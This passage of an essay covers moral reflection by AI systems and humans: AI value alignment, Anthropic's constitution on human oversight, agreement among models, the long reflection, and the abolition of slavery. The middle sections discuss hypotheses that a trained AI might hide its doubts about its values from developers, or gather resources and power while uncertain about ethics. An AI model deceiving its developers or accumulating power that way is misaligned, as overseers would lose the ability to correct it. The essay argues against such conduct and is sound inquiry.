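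*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026) argues that removing a bias does not guarantee good judgement. The random killer, for example, would give the same answer however the question was worded, and so would show no framing bias, but would still have bad moral judgement.

### Conclusions that seem strange

Around 1785 Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay against punishing sex between men, but he didn't dare publish it. If an AI system had made the same argument then, raters would probably have marked it down and trained it to stop. In their Forethought conversation, Adelstein and Moorhouse discuss how selecting against moral conclusions that seem weird to people could lock in something mediocre.

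Raters have good reason to be suspicious of strange moral conclusions, since most are probably wrong. If one in twenty is right, a rater who rejects them all will be correct 95 per cent of the time. But a system trained by that rater will never correct an error that nearly everyone shares, and finding such errors is one of the main reasons to want AI systems to reflect.

Anthropic deals with this by setting different standards for Claude's thinking and its conduct in Claude's constitution, which the company published in January 2026 and Carlsmith helped write. Anthropic asks Claude to treat moral questions as open, to spread its confidence over several ethical views instead of adopting one, and to adjust principles and intuitions in light of each other. Claude may reach unusual conclusions in discussion, but by default it should behave conventionally, and it should treat a serious conflict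 with widely shared values as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong, however convincing that reasoning seems.

This guidance shapes Claude as well as informing the public about it. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, told Lawfare that Claude is "almost like the primary audience" for the document, because the company uses it in training.

Separating thought from conduct seems sensible. Bentham could have told a friend what he thought without breaking any law, and an AI system can likewise report a strange conclusion for people to examine instead of acting on it. But training that discourages strange conduct might also make strange thoughts rarer, and developers would find this hard to notice because a system that never reaches an unusual conclusion looks well behaved. The advice to adjust principles and intuitions together also assumes the method of reflective equilibrium. One commenter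 on Carlsmith's essay thinks it could be a mistake to define good philosophy partly by that method, since some philosophers reject it.

### Can a system be both aligned and good at philosophy?

Dai has argued that making an AI system serve human values may conflict with making it philosophically competent. The argument runs as follows.

1. Philosophers haven't settled what values are, so a competent reasoner should be uncertain about this too.
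2. On some of the views it should take seriously, serving human values could be wrong. If moral realism is true, people may be mistaken about morality, and the system should perhaps follow morality instead. If an agent's real values are the ones it would reach through reflection, the system's own may differ from anybody else's.
3. So a competent system can't be completely certain that it should serve human values.

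Developers who train a system to be certain of this may therefore damage its reasoning. The system might come to deny that there are moral truths, because that view fits best with doing what people want. It might say it is uncertain but never apply that uncertainty to its own values. Or it might work out that its certainty is unjustified and learn to hide that conclusion from its developers. Dai came to the argument only recently and is unsure how much weight to give it.

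The conclusion follows from the premises, but it rules out only complete certainty, which a system doesn't need in order to be reliable. A surgeon may doubt every philosophical account of consent and still never operate without the patient's consent. A system asked to design cheaper cages for hens could say that it thinks the project may be wrong, and then either do the work or openly refuse. It can do either without being sure what values are, and without deceiving or resisting anyone.

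Dai expects a more worrying response. A strategically competent system that was unsure about ethics might gather resources to keep its options open until it had found the answers. But such a system should also suspect that its training has left it with faults it can't see. Letting people correct it would help guard against those faults, while gathering power would magnify them.

This reply works less well if people are usually the ones in error. Dai points out that a system much wiser than people would often have to accept corrections it had good reason to think wrong. Dale and Saad go further in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, arguing that aligning AI with human preferences could just as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one, given humanity's moral record.

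In its constitution, Anthropic accepts part of this drawback. It wants Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, and doesn't want that priority to depend on Claude's doubts about its own judgement. Claude should hold to it even when resisting would be right, because people can't yet tell those cases from ones where the system is mistaken. This is a good reason while people lack the means to check a system's values, but it will weaken as those means improve.

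Developers might also divide the work between one system that investigates moral questions without controlling anything and others that only carry out instructions. This would reduce the pressure to make the investigating system agree with people, though someone would still have to decide which of its findings to use.

Researchers could look for the damage that Dai predicts by asking a system whether an imaginary robot should always obey its makers, and then asking the same question about the system itself. If it gives strong arguments on both sides for the robot but none against its own obedience, its training has probably taught it not to apply that reasoning to its own case.

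### What agreement between systems would show

Adelstein thinks the most promising plan comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent systems with different epistemic constitutions, which are broad rules for forming beliefs. One system might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, another to simple theories. The developers would test the systems in mathematics, science and forecasting, where they can check the answers, and then ask the best performers moral questions. If systems with very different rules agreed, this would be some evidence that they had found the truth.

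Success on questions with checkable answers would rule out many bad habits of reasoning. A system with a rule like the man's creed would soon fall behind in physics. But such success might not settle the choices that matter most in ethics. Two systems could share all their rules for handling evidence, except that one treats disgust as a sign that an act is wrong and the other ignores it. They would predict elections and eclipses equally well. Adelstein acknowledges the problem and says that a system may need the right starting intuitions as well as the right methods.

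Agreement among AI systems would be strong evidence that they are right only if their mistakes were independent. Suppose ten systems each have a 70 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no moral question correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated and all ten agree, the odds that they are right are almost 5,000 to 1. Now suppose there is a one in five chance that their common training data leads them all to the same answer, which is no more likely to be right than a single system's. If all ten agree, the chance that they are right is then only 73 per cent, barely higher than for one system, because about 90 per cent of unanimous verdicts would come from the common data.

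Today's systems are far from independent of one another. Their developers train them on much of the same human writing, and Huang found that models from three companies ranked the dilemmas in broadly similar ways. They can also share people's mistakes. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that people and language models are both biased towards blaming driverless cars. Ten models might well agree that a driverless car was at fault in a crash, and human raters would see nothing wrong with the verdict. Giving the models different rules for weighing evidence would not help much if they had all learned the bias from their training texts.

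Developers could make agreement more informative by varying the training data as well as the rules. They might train one system mainly on Chinese texts, another on Indian ones and a third on nothing written after 1900, and use different raters for each. Agreement on a conclusion that most of those texts reject would be especially informative, because the systems couldn't simply have copied it. Even then, a shared training method could have given them all the same error, as chatbot training may have done with omission bias.

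Disagreement would be useful too. If the systems that ignored disgust and those that relied on it reached different verdicts, people would at least know which assumption to examine.

All this matters most if there are moral truths for the systems to find. If values depend on who holds them, ten systems could agree and still be wrong about what a particular person values.

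## What could correct errors that a reflector cannot see?

The main question about any safeguard is whether it adds a check that doesn't share the reflector's flaw. A person can't find the errors that her own flaw hides from her by reviewing her conclusions again, and ten AI systems can't correct one another's mistake if they all learned it from the same texts.

### More time to think

In 2018 the philosopher William MacAskill proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would spend a very long time on moral questions before doing anything it can't undo, such as settling other star systems. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects early descriptions of the idea. In one interview MacAskill imagined perhaps ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and in another he suggested a million years. He pointed out that Aristotle, who was brilliant and cared deeply about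 ethics, defended slavery because he thought some people couldn't have good things without it. MacAskill expects that people today are making mistakes just as bad.

Toby Ord developed the idea in *The Precipice* (2020). People would first reduce the risk of extinction and other permanent disasters to a very low level, and then reflect for centuries or more. Ordinary life would go on meanwhile, as it did during the Renaissance. People could act without a complete answer, but they would need to be confident about the broad aim before each irreversible step.

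The delay would use up little of humanity's future. If people have a billion years left on Earth, 10,000 years is the equivalent of about seven hours in an 80-year life. But they would have to survive the delay, and with a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe per century, they would have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting 100 centuries. For a 90 per cent chance, the risk would have to be about 0.1 per cent per century, whereas Ord put the risk for this century at one in six.

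Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, objects that small choices often add up, within a few decades, to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. He argues that preventing such changes for centuries would require a world government far more intrusive than one that only had to prevent nuclear war. People might also grow used to a static world of discussion, which might last forever if any small group could veto ending it. Ord replies that this is a straw man, because he and MacAskill want to delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading across the galaxy, rather than ban all new technology. His reply answers the charge that they would freeze society, but not the point about small choices. For example, nobody decided that cities should depend on cars, and it would now be very hard to rebuild them.

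In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker (2020) doubts that people could remove the great risks without first making momentous decisions. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* explains that removing nearly all risk would probably require irreversible choices about world government, space settlement and enhancing human minds, which people were supposed to postpone until they had reflected.

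Stocker also suggests that moral philosophy may need to happen in the middle of real life, and *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that limits on physical progress could make people less rational and less capable of moral progress. This is a serious worry, because people who stop trying new things no longer see the results, which are among the few checks that don't depend on their opinions.

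Time alone doesn't remove a flaw. If Aristotle had lived for another 10,000 years among the same friends, he might only have found better arguments for slavery. But over 10,000 years there would normally be about 400 new generations, who would grow up in different circumstances and know different things. A long reflection could correct shared errors if it let these people overturn what their ancestors had settled.

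### What AI can speed up

Adelstein argues in *For A Deep Reflection* that AI could shorten the long reflection, since a few years of reflection with AI might achieve more than a thousand years without it. He adds that anyone who doubts that more reflection would improve big decisions should want less of it, because the present amount is unlikely to be exactly right. But a flawed reflector may need a different kind of reflection, not more or less of the same kind. Aisha, the pilot at risk of hypoxia, wouldn't gain much by doing her sum ten more times and should ask her colleague on the ground to do it instead.

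One of Adelstein's readers objects that any step of reasoning may be wrong, so people who reason for a long time without testing their conclusions against the world are likely to end up badly wrong. An argument with 50 independent steps, each 98 per cent reliable, has only a 36 per cent chance of containing no mistakes. AI systems could produce such arguments very quickly.

Stefan Torges's essay *How long is the long reflection?* (Forethought, November 2026) distinguishes learning, which is reaching more accurate beliefs, from becoming, which is changing what one values and how one decides. AI can speed up learning enormously, but Torges thinks becoming happens only through a person's own experience and practice, over something like a human lifetime.

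Suppose an AI system simulates a vengeful man's future many times and tells him that if he became a more whole person, he would give up his desire for revenge. He now knows this, but he still wants revenge. He could let an AI decide for him, but he would have to choose for himself whether it should act on his present values, the values he would come to have, or moral truths, if there are any. Torges concludes that people could finish reflecting in months only by handing their authority to future selves they would find extremely alien.

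Torges may exaggerate how slowly people have to change. Huckleberry Finn grew fond of Jim after only a few weeks on a raft, and some people give up a grudge after one conversation. The simulations also give the vengeful man useful evidence if nearly all the versions of him with very different lives gave up revenge, because those versions don't share his present mood. He would still need a reason to trust the AI that ran the simulations.

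### Correcting the reflectors

In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai argues that people are too flawed to build powerful AI safely, to oversee it, or to serve as the model for its values. Dai considers these flaws a bigger problem than lack of time, and says that correcting them will require a long process, which may fail.

Dai lists eight human flaws. People have no workable moral framework, since all the main theories have serious problems. They are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and they don't realize how bad. They treat morality as a status game that discourages careful thought. They want power and status for themselves, but rarely mention this when they discuss how to improve the world. Flattery, infatuation, hero worship and plausible arguments can easily mislead them. They don't understand the nature of philosophy well enough to know how to improve at it. And because they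 underestimate how flawed they are, they put too much faith in partial solutions, such as making AI obedient or making sure the right people build it first.

Some of these flaws would also affect people's judgement of whether they had reflected enough. A society that overrates its philosophy might stop after fifty years, convinced that it had found the answer. Dai's evidence of overconfidence includes FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022 and whose founder said he wanted to do as much good as possible. One commenter replies that FTX looks like fraud and bad incentives, not bad philosophy. One company is weak evidence about humanity, but philosophers' long record of confident disagreement suggests that Dai is at least partly right.

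Dai is hopeful because people seem to have made moral progress over a very long time, for reasons nobody fully understands. That progress may continue if people preserve the conditions that allowed it and give nobody the power to derail it permanently. But it is hard to preserve the right conditions without knowing which ones mattered. Another commenter thinks the causes are clear, and says that machines made it easier to live well without slaves and television made it riskier for famous people to seem cruel. If so, progress could stop or reverse once decency again required greater sacrifice.

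Ord replied that he sees the two ideas as parts of the same thing. Most of Dai's list concerns the abilities people need to gain moral knowledge, and improving them would be part of a long reflection. Like Dai, he wants to continue the messy process of philosophy, politics, religion and civil society that has improved morals over thousands of years. He is wary of giving it a formal structure because that could make it more likely to get stuck. Both think it should come before superintelligence. But Ord isn't sure that the claim "humans are bad at philosophy" can be made meaningful, presumably because it is unclear what people should be compared with.

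They still disagree about what should come first. Ord would make humanity secure and then reflect. Dai thinks people can't be secure until they have largely corrected themselves, because they might lock in a mistake early or stop reflecting too soon. Ord expects such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. That may be true of a religion that takes centuries to spread, but people would have less time to notice a persuasive AI system that reached everyone in a year. Under Dai's order, though, people would have to live with the risk of permanent disaster for as long as the correction took.

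### Designing a better procedure

A carefully designed procedure might correct people faster than history has. In a series of essays on moral anti-realism, Lukas Gloor divides such a procedure into a reflection environment, which is everything a person can use, and a reflection strategy, which is how they use it. His favourite environment might be a comfortable house by a lake, with a superintelligent adviser that tries not to favour any values. People could use virtual reality to find out what they would think if they had read the same books in a different order or grown up in a poorer family. They could have copies of themselves live through these experiments and report back.

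Experiments like these could provide a check that doesn't share the person's flaw. A man who suspects that he opposes inheritance tax only because his parents were rich could compare his view with that of a copy who grew up poor. But he would have to suspect his upbringing's influence before he thought to make this comparison. A woman who gives no weight to those who can't speak for themselves might test whether class, religion and gender have shaped her views, but never think to question her disregard for chickens.

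Gloor describes strategies that range from open-minded to conservative. People with an open-minded strategy try to learn as much as possible before committing to anything, while people with a conservative strategy protect some of their convictions from the start. He thinks neither is better for everyone. The man with the creed is an extreme conservative, and would leave the house with all the errors he brought. An extremely open-minded person might never reach a conclusion, or might read the egoist novel and have no conviction strong enough to make her distrust it.

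Gloor also lists several ways that a procedure could go wrong.

- The environment could be so strange, and the time in it so long, that people break down or adopt some set of values just to be finished.
- The copies might refuse to cooperate with the experiments.
- Attackers could simulate the person's reflection to find out how to influence its result.
- Someone might begin an experiment on pleasure, stay in it for centuries and forget what they had wanted to find out.
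- Some arguments could persuade people by exploiting the way their minds work. Gloor imagines a sweet so delicious that people would give up all their other values for more of it, and would feel they had discovered a moral truth.
- An adviser built to be neutral might still steer people, since it can't do philosophy without some method of its own.

Even a pleasant environment could change people's values. Nobody by the lake is hungry or in danger, so a woman who has devoted her life to famine relief might lose her sense of urgency there. If she spends years alone, loneliness may affect her judgement, but if she brings her friends, she may start to agree with them to please them.

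People have to settle all these matters before they start, using the judgement that the procedure is meant to improve. Gloor concludes that if they are qualified to do this, they may also be qualified to form some moral convictions early. Most people have much more practice at judging cruelty than at planning a series of simulated lives. They can use that judgement to test the procedure, since they would have good reason to blame it if it ended by recommending torture. But a citizen of ancient Athens could have used the same argument to protect his belief in slavery.

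Having someone else design the reflection procedure might help. A socialist and a libertarian, for example, could choose each other's books, advisers and experiments. Each would then face tests chosen by someone with different blind spots, although that person might also be trying to convert them.

### Asking people with different blind spots

A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* notes that self-correction often starts with other people. On this view, societies have made moral progress partly because ideas spread slowly among many people who had different blind spots and could point out one another's errors. Disagreement gives people a reason to re-examine what they had taken for granted, even though it doesn't show who is wrong.

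Large numbers of people add little if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose n people each estimate a quantity, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. Their average is then only as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent people. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 people are as accurate as about 9.2 independent ones, and 1,000 people are as accurate as about 9.9. If the thousand all begin to consult the same chatbot and the correlation rises to 0.5, they are only as accurate as about 2. Few moral questions have a numerical answer, but in ethics too, one person from a different background may add more than another 900 from the same background.

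Just hearing other people's answers can make a person's own answer less independent. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues reported an experiment in which 144 students in Switzerland estimated facts such as the country's population density. When the students could see one another's answers and revise their own, the answers became more alike but not more accurate as a group, and the students became more confident. So it would be better for members of an ethics committee to write down their opinions before they discuss a case.

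People may also hide their disagreement. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants compared the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. They went along with the actors about 37 per cent of the time. When one actor gave the right answer, they made about a quarter as many mistakes. Participants could see which line was longer, so the dissenter mostly helped them say what they already thought. On a moral question, a dissenter might also make people notice something new.

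The same commenter warns that a few AI systems could come to dominate society's discussions, each producing a huge amount of text with little variety. If most of a town's 50,000 residents consulted the same three chatbots, they would still argue with one another, but they might not notice that certain objections had stopped coming up.

To correct a reflector's errors, outsiders need to know something the reflector doesn't, or to reason well where the reflector reasons badly. Independence from the reflector's flaws isn't enough, since a coin toss is independent of them too. Outsiders may also have their own interests, and another commenter observes that people tend to become more like what their correctors want. If values depend on the valuer, an outsider who disagrees may simply want something different and have found no error.

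### How outsiders helped to end slavery

In 1781 the crew of the *Zong*, a British slave ship, threw about 130 Africans into the sea. The ship's owners then claimed on their insurance, saying the ship had been running out of water. The insurers refused to pay, but in March 1783 a London jury sided with the owners. The judge, Lord Mansfield, later remarked that the jury had treated the case as if the crew had thrown horses overboard.

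The court checked the owners' claim only for errors about insurance. Olaudah Equiano, a former slave, saw the case as murder, so he took the news to the campaigner Granville Sharp. Sharp tried and failed to have the crew prosecuted, but the case later became one of the abolition campaign's best-known examples of what the slave trade was like.

Outsiders continued to lead the campaign. Nine of the twelve founders of the London abolition committee of 1787 were Quakers, whose religion kept them out of Parliament and the English universities. Equiano published his life story in 1789 and toured Britain to promote it. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue also rebelled in 1791 and eventually founded Haiti. In Jamaica, tens of thousands rebelled at Christmas 1831, and the colonial authorities executed more than 300 of them. Less than two years later, Parliament passed an act to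 abolish slavery in most of the British Empire.

The history of British abolition shows that people outside a ruling group can see a wrong that its courts, churches and parliament have overlooked for generations. Historians still disagree about how much the outsiders' arguments contributed, compared with economics, religion, the rebellions and the reform of Parliament in 1832. A planter who gave up slavery because he feared a rebellion may not have corrected his moral view. Parliament paid the slave owners £20 million in compensation and the people they had enslaved nothing, so it had accepted only part of the outsiders' argument.

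The case also doesn't prove that outsiders are usually right. It is a natural example because nearly everyone now agrees with the abolitionists, while few people remember the outsiders whose ideas came to nothing or did harm. Even people who had suffered from slavery didn't always reject it altogether. The Jamaican Maroons, communities descended largely from people who had escaped slavery, agreed in treaties with the British around 1740 to return new runaways.

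### Keeping mistakes small and reversible

If people can't find their errors yet, they can try to limit the damage. Ord suggests closing off as few options as possible. People could delay irreversible choices, or allow them only with a large supermajority, as many countries do with changes to their constitutions. MacAskill thinks it would be reckless to tell a very capable AI system to work out what is right and then do it, even if moral realism is true. He would have AI systems supply arguments and perhaps new moral experiences, while people made the judgements. He would transfer decisions to AI only gradually, if at all.

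None of this provides a check that is free of the reflector's flaw. It only leaves room for such a check to have an effect later. In an essay that MichaelA quotes, Gloor makes a related point about leaving moral questions to our descendants because they will be better placed to answer them. If careful and compassionate people are in charge by then, most of the terrible futures will already have been avoided. The greater danger is that such people never gain control. The option to change course would then be worth little, because a dictator with the power to reverse a cruel policy might never want to.

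Delaying a decision to keep options open can also be cruel to people who are already suffering, even when it suits those deciding. In 1792 the House of Commons voted to end the slave trade gradually. The trade continued until the Act of 1807, and in those years British ships carried hundreds of thousands more Africans across the Atlantic.

People could also avoid pursuing any one set of values to the extreme, because any process of reflection only approximates what they care about. The harder they pursue an approximation, the further the result may be from what they wanted. The commenter who wrote about blind spots suggests starting with changes that almost nobody thinks unethical, such as ending poverty or replacing factory-farmed meat with plants that taste just as good.

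Population ethics provides an example. Suppose a barely happy life scores 1 point. Totalists would count a billion such lives as a gain of a billion points. Critical-level theorists subtract a threshold from each life's score, so if the threshold is 2, they would count the same lives as a loss of a billion points. Anyone unsure which view is right has a good reason not to fill a galaxy with barely happy people.

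Restraint has drawbacks, though. In *For A Deep Reflection*, Adelstein argues that following the wrong moral theory would lose most of the value people could achieve, but so would settling the universe without any plan. If one theory is right, a cautious compromise might achieve only a small part of the value that following it would. That loss seems worth accepting while people can still change their minds, since they can pursue a theory more fully once they have better reasons to believe it, but can't reverse the settlement of a galaxy.

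The same commenter also proposes, more drastically, holding future changes to the values that humanity has in 2026. If nearly everyone later adopts values that people in 2026 would hate, some all-consuming ideology has probably taken over. The people of 2026 wouldn't have been exposed to that ideology, so a record of their values would provide a check without that particular flaw.

But it would preserve all the old flaws. The commenter admits that earlier civilizations with the same rule might have made wives' obedience to their husbands permanent. Adelstein thinks that people who had reached the stars a few hundred years ago might have taken slavery with them, and that sixty years ago they would have taken segregation. Whatever date is chosen for the baseline, the choice is still between drift and rigidity.

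A baseline would do less harm as an alarm than as a veto. If a society was about to adopt something that people in 2026 would have hated, it could wait ten years, publish its reasons and ask for objections from people who hadn't taken part in the change. The abolitionists would have set off such an alarm in 1787 and could have answered objections with evidence about the slave ships. A cult that forbade its members to speak to critics would have more trouble answering them. Many enslaved people would still have died because of the delay, so the alarm should apply mainly to changes that are hard to reverse. Abolishing the slave trade was not one of those changes.

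It also matters whose values go into the baseline. In Jamaica in 1787, enslaved people outnumbered white people by about ten to one. A record of the planters' values would have protected slavery, but a record of everybody's values probably wouldn't have. Asking everybody in 2026 would avoid that mistake but leave out chickens and people who haven't been born yet.
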